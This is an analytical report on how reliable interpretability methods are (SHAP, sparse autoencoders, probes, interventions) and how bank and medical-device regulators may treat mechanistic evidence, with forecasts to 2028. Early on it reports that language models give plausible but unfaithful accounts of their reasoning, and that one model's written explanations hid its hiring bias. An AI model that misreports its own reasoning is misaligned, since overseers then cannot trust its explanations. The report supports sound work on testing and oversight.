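Language models make it easy to produce readable explanations. Evite and colleagues note that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP scores into plain English for staff. The scores may misrepresent how the credit model works, and the language model may add errors when it describes them. A bank can check the wording against the scores, but that doesn't test whether the scores are accurate.

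A credit officer can also ask the drafting model why it recommended caution, and the model will generate a plausible answer the same way it generates any other text. Sarkar (2024) argues that such answers are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks support this, since Claude 4 Sonnet's written explanations did not reveal its bias.

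In the same experiments, though, reasoning before answering sometimes removed the bias, so the written reasoning probably affected the decisions. It can still leave out other influences, so a validator should test a stated reason like any other claim. If the drafting model writes that it recommended caution because revenue was falling, the validator can raise the revenue figures in the loan file, run the model several times, and see whether the recommendation changes.

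### Is mechanistic evidence safer?

An explanation can be theater even when its evidence comes from inside the network. Guided Backpropagation uses the network's internals but has failed tests of its explanations, and mechanistic methods have failed similar tests.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored the description by how well a language model could use it to identify the words that activated the feature. In many settings, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

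The scores fell to roughly chance when the researchers replaced the input words with random noise, so they do measure something. A random network apparently passes on patterns already in the text. Its features tended to respond to one or a few words, while the trained models' features became less tied to particular words in later layers. A vendor could therefore find a feature in the drafting model that responds to the word "lawsuit" and label it correctly, even if the model had learned nothing about lawsuits.

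The partly random autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested also did nearly as well on interpretability, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares results like these to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, where a probe could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

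Correcting for chance would solve only part of the problem. The paper argues that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, even when causal methods are used.

Interventions still have an advantage over heatmaps because they can show that an explanation is wrong, whereas a heatmap alone gives no prediction to test. Suppose a vendor claims that certain components of the transaction model carry information about salary gaps. Swapping those components' activations between customers should then change the default probability in a predictable direction, and if it doesn't, that is evidence against the claim. Predictions like this have failed in research, for example when Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried digit in addition and found no convincing evidence of it.

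But interventions have this advantage because they are experiments, and analysts can experiment on heatmaps too. The maker of the X-ray model could blank out the highlighted area and check whether the urgency score falls. Interventions also lose much of their advantage if analysts can keep adjusting the explanation until it fits. Sutter and colleagues did this on purpose when they matched an algorithm perfectly to networks with random weights.

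### Four tests for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by asking the vendor for a random-model baseline, which repeats the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test. If training made no difference, the real network would have only a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of scoring higher than all of them. The size of the difference also matters. If a probe for irregular income is 88% accurate on the transaction model and 85% accurate on the random copies, training explains very little of its accuracy. The vendor could also randomize a single layer to see if the finding depends on what that layer learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of check a low bar, so passing it should not be enough on its own.

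The vendor should also make a prediction in advance. It might predict that delaying a salary deposit by 30 days will raise the default probability by at least 2 percentage points for most customers with less than $500 in their account, and by less than half a point for most with more than $5,000. The second half is more informative, because any credit officer could guess that a late salary raises risk. Lan and colleagues warn about studies that use hand-picked examples, so the reviewer should choose the customers and ask for the failures as well as the successes.

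A planted fault tests whether the method can find a problem when there is one. The reviewer could have someone train ten versions of the X-ray model and teach five of them to rely on a faint mark in the corner of the image. The vendor's analysts, who know only that five are faulty, must then pick them out. There are 252 ways to choose five models from ten, so analysts who guessed would have a 0.4% chance of finding all five and about a 10% chance of finding at least four. Finding four out of five would therefore be weaker evidence than it sounds. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

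Tests with a known answer can distinguish methods that otherwise look alike. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, four types of sparse autoencoder reconstructed the data about equally well, but one recovered 43% of the known features while the others each recovered at most 9%.

Finally, the reviewer should name a decision that the explanation could change. Before reading the vendor's report, a bank's validators could write down which findings would make them reject the transaction model, restrict its use or order more tests. They don't need the report if no finding would lead them to do any of these things.

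The hospital can test this directly for explanations that users see. In the insulin-dosing study *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly gave doctors faulty explanations in ten cases by shuffling the reasons for the AI's recommended dose. The hospital could do something similar with old X-rays, showing radiologists the real heatmap for half of the images and a heatmap from another patient for the rest. The test should include plenty of images that the model ranked wrongly. If the radiologists catch as many of those mistakes with the wrong heatmaps as with the real ones, the hospital might as well remove the heatmaps.

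## Are regulators likely to accept this evidence?

Regulators can permit, expect or require a type of evidence. As of late 2026, they only permit mechanistic evidence, which means a bank or manufacturer can file it alongside other evidence. If examiners expected it, they would ask questions when it was missing, and if a rule required it, leaving it out would be a violation.

| Degree of uptake | Banks | Medical devices |
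|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Yes, the US agencies accept interpretability measures for models in scope | Yes, a manufacturer may submit any form of evidence to the FDA |
| Expected | No, some supervisors expect explainability but leave the method to the bank | No, reviewers mainly expect evidence of performance |
| Required | No | No |

Examiners can come to expect interpretability evidence even if regulators publish nothing new. Suppose an examiner asks five banks how they know that their credit models don't use neighborhood as a proxy for race. All five send approval rates by group, and one also sends results from a probe, an intervention and an input test. The examiner may well ask the other four for something similar the next year, and they would probably comply, since banks also treated the 2011 guidance as nearly mandatory.

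### How feature attribution entered lending

The history of SHAP and similar methods is the best precedent. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Lenders that had started using tree ensembles were already legally required to give refused applicants specific reasons, and SHAP gave them a way to produce reasons. The software was free and worked with any model, so data scientists adopted it before regulators took a position.

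On March 29, 2021, five US agencies asked for comments on how financial institutions use AI and manage its risks, according to Troutman's *Banking Regulatory Agencies Seek Information on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They asked, for example, how institutions used after-the-fact explanation methods to assess conceptual soundness. In a footnote to its first circular on AI lending (2022, since withdrawn), the CFPB acknowledged that some lenders relied on such methods, but said that a lender must still be able to check that the explanations are accurate.

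FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology in finance, published its first results the same year. Working with researchers at Stanford, it tested tools from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on credit models. To see whether a tool had found the real reasons for a refusal, the researchers changed the inputs it had named and checked how far the applicant's predicted risk fell. Some tools did well even on complex models, but none was best at everything, and the results depended on how people used them. The study gave lenders a qualified but independent endorsement to cite.

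The US banking agencies did not mention "interpretability measures" in their model risk guidance until 2026, nine years after SHAP appeared. By then SHAP was widely used for credit risk and money-laundering checks, as Evite and colleagues note, although staff at the UK's PRA had concluded that it was likely to mislead. Banks can therefore use a method for years while it remains unsettled whether the method is accurate enough.

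Mechanistic methods lack most of the advantages that helped SHAP. They need access to the network and people who know how to study it, and no law creates a problem that only they can solve. Counting another nine years from 2024, when researchers at Discover published their study of GPT-2, gives 2033. That could be too pessimistic, because the guidance already has a category that mechanistic evidence fits, and AI agents may soon do much of the analysis. But mechanistic evidence also has to compete with SHAP, which had no established method to displace.

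### Signals from bank supervisors

In April 2026, the US banking agencies announced that they would ask for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC. On July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. If the agencies use it to ask what banks have learned from their models' activations, they are at least considering this kind of evidence.

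Regulators may never write detailed rules for generative AI. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators have signaled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. If so, examiners' questions are a better guide to what supervisors want.

Regulators' questions so far have been mostly about control. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking whether banks could shut down their AI systems and whether vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' own standards. They also asked whether a system could access or infer data beyond its authorized limits. An interpretability probe could help answer that last question by showing whether a network has inferred a customer's sex or neighborhood from other data, though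 the examiners may have been asking about confidential files instead. According to Reuters, they only wanted to understand how banks use AI.

By October, regulators' concerns had moved further toward security. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Probes that raise alerts might help a bank control an agent, but identifying a circuit in a model would not help it restore payments after a cyberattack. Supervisors have limited time and seem to be spending little of it on how networks compute their answers.

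A new expectation is more likely to appear in the OCC's November framework for examiners than in a formal rule. The OCC (2026) calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. One of its six pillars, assurance, covers evidence that controls keep working, including testing, documentation and independent challenge. The OCC could add analysis of a model's internals as an example of such evidence for high-consequence uses without creating a legal duty.

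State examiners could also act first, because the playbook Pape describes already lists documents they can request. However, many of the banks they supervise are small and buy their models from vendors, so these banks would have little internal evidence to provide.

There is political pressure for stricter supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which have excluded agentic AI from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. The senator was concerned about AI-enabled risk in general, but examiners who can criticize banks more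 freely can also press them harder on weak validation files.

### Signals from device regulators

The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, include finalizing its 2025 draft on AI devices and writing a draft on generative AI. Taylor reports that the priority lists contain seven final documents and only one new draft, which suggests that the agency considers generative AI urgent. One of the seven is left over from the previous year, so listed documents are not always published on time. The FDA accepted comments on the priorities until November 30.

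Neither document seems likely to require mechanistic evidence, because the FDA has so far concentrated on performance. US and UK officials met in Boston in October and discussed what RAPS described as "streamlined" frameworks for generative AI. Officials who want a lighter process are unlikely to start by asking every manufacturer for mechanistic evidence.

The De Novo route offers a faster way to bring mechanistic evidence into regulation. Suppose a manufacturer seeks authorization for a new type of device that summarizes patient records, and includes a test of the model's internals showing that a known shortcut does not affect the summaries. If the FDA found the test convincing, it could make a similar test one of the special controls for that device type. That single decision could move mechanistic evidence from permitted to required, but only for that type of device. The FDA would probably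 prefer a test of outputs if one worked equally well.

### Technical standards

Reviewers currently lack an agreed way to run and report an analysis, and a standard could provide one. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It describes what different people may want from an explanation and methods for providing one, but it does not set a threshold that a probe or circuit must meet to pass validation.

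Vendors are more likely to mention ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organization. An outside body can certify that a company follows it. A bank would learn from the certificate that the vendor has procedures for assessing risks and assigning responsibility, but not what makes the drafting model leave information out of a memo.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked for standards on ten topics, including transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Explainability is not a separate topic, so any requirement for it would probably come under transparency or oversight. The standards missed their original deadline of April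 2025, and the delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Standards committees usually write down methods that practitioners already agree on. Researchers still disagree about which ablation to use and how to measure faithfulness, so a standard for circuits would be premature. A standard for reporting circuits is more realistic, because it could require analysts to list their settings, controls and the cases where the analysis failed without specifying which method is best.

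### What practitioners say

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees put accuracy and compliance first, and treated cost and speed as secondary constraints that determined what was practical. Mechanistic analysis is expensive, and its results are hard for most staff to understand. A bank would therefore have the most reason to pay for it if it solved a compliance problem.

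The sample is too small to show how common these views are. But they fit earlier research that the paper reviews, which found that staff usually want an explanation they can use in a file note or a reply to a regulator. A circuit would need to be translated into that kind of explanation, as when "components in layers 8 to 10" was translated into a gap in salary deposits.

Many banks have yet to settle more basic questions, such as whether to validate a given language model. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of multipurpose AI systems. Risk.net found that only two of 13 banks validate language models by default, which suggests that the others decide case by case or use other controls. A bank that has not decided whether to validate the model it uses for drafting is unlikely to study that model's activations.

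In a paper on the older model risk guidance, Google argues that regulators should rely primarily on extensive, continuing tests of outcomes, and treats explainability as useful but secondary. This position benefits Google, which sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. It is also close to what the FDA does, and the limits of current mechanistic methods partly support it.

### Who could study a vendor's model?

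If the bank rents its drafting model, it can get internal evidence in three main ways.

| Source of evidence | Who examines the network | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor attestation | The vendor | It can cover the exact version the bank uses | The vendor chooses what to test and report |
| Third-party audit | An independent specialist | Many customers can share the cost | It may not cover the bank's own use |
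| Open-weight model | The bank, or a specialist it hires | The bank can choose and repeat the tests | The bank must run the model and find the expertise |

A vendor attestation is the easiest to get and the least independent. The bank could make it more useful by writing the test itself. For example, it could send the vendor 300 invented loan files that each mention a lawsuit, and ask for both the memos and the alerts from the vendor's probe. The bank could then check which memos omit the lawsuit and count how many of those omissions the probe caught. It would not need to see the weights or reveal its own customers' data. It would still have to trust that the vendor ran the same version of the model that the vendor's customers use.

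An independent auditor could check that too, if the vendor allowed access to its systems under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose an audit costs $600,000. No bank would pay that alone to check a drafting tool, but 40 banks could split it for $15,000 each. If the vendor released three versions a year and each needed a new audit, the annual cost per bank would rise to $45,000. There is also no established qualification for auditing neural networks' internals, and an auditor paid by the vendor may be reluctant to report bad news.

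A bank or hospital that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, controls the version and can repeat a test at any time. But it may not know what data the developer used for training, and the model may perform worse than the best commercial ones. Many strong open-weight models also come from China, which could prompt questions from US examiners. A bank also cannot study an open-weight model and apply the results to a different model that it rents.

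How much evidence banks get will probably depend on their contracts with vendors. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a trade blog, gives the example of a vendor's assistant that helps analysts sort credit applications. The contract gives the bank no access to explanation data, but the bank still has to tell refused applicants why they were refused. It therefore has a legal problem even though the assistant falls outside the model risk guidance. A bank should ask for access and for advance notice of updates before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power.

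In September 2026, US agencies proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Banks could use the consultation to ask regulators for a standard set of evidence from AI vendors. But the agencies simplified their expectations for validating vendor models in April, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, so they may not want to add to them now.

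### Forecasts for finance and healthcare

In finance, supervisors will most likely still permit mechanistic evidence at the end of 2028 but seldom see it. There is perhaps a 20% chance that by then a major bank supervisor will explicitly mention analysis of a network's activations in guidance or examination material, and about a 2% chance that one will require it. These figures, and the healthcare figures below, are rough judgments. The UK may be the most likely place for supervisors to start expecting such evidence, because PRA staff have already found serious faults in the usual alternatives. So far, however, the staff have suggested considering simpler models.

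A public failure would raise these chances most, especially if a bank's model had passed its output tests and investigators then found the cause inside the network. An independent trial would also help. FinRegLab or a similar body could plant faults in credit models, give one team internal access and another only inputs and outputs, and compare how many faults each team found. If the team with internal access found clearly more, examiners would have a reason to ask for internal evidence. The chances would fall if interpretable models became accurate enough to replace networks like the transaction model.

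In healthcare, the FDA will probably continue to rely on performance studies through 2028, occasionally supplemented by internal analysis. There is perhaps a 15% chance that it will recommend such analysis in guidance, and about a 3% chance that it will require it for at least one device type, most likely through special controls. The generative AI draft is the document to watch. If the FDA asked foundation model developers to include internal tests in their master files, device manufacturers could cite those tests, which would greatly reduce the problem of access.

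The FDA could change its approach quickly if a shortcut that clinical testing had missed caused a serious injury. But if the manufacturer could have found the shortcut by testing more varied patients, the agency would probably just ask for better test data. Regulators could also become less willing to accept mechanistic evidence if a manufacturer used a circuit to argue that its device was safe and the device then harmed patients through a mechanism that the analysts had missed.
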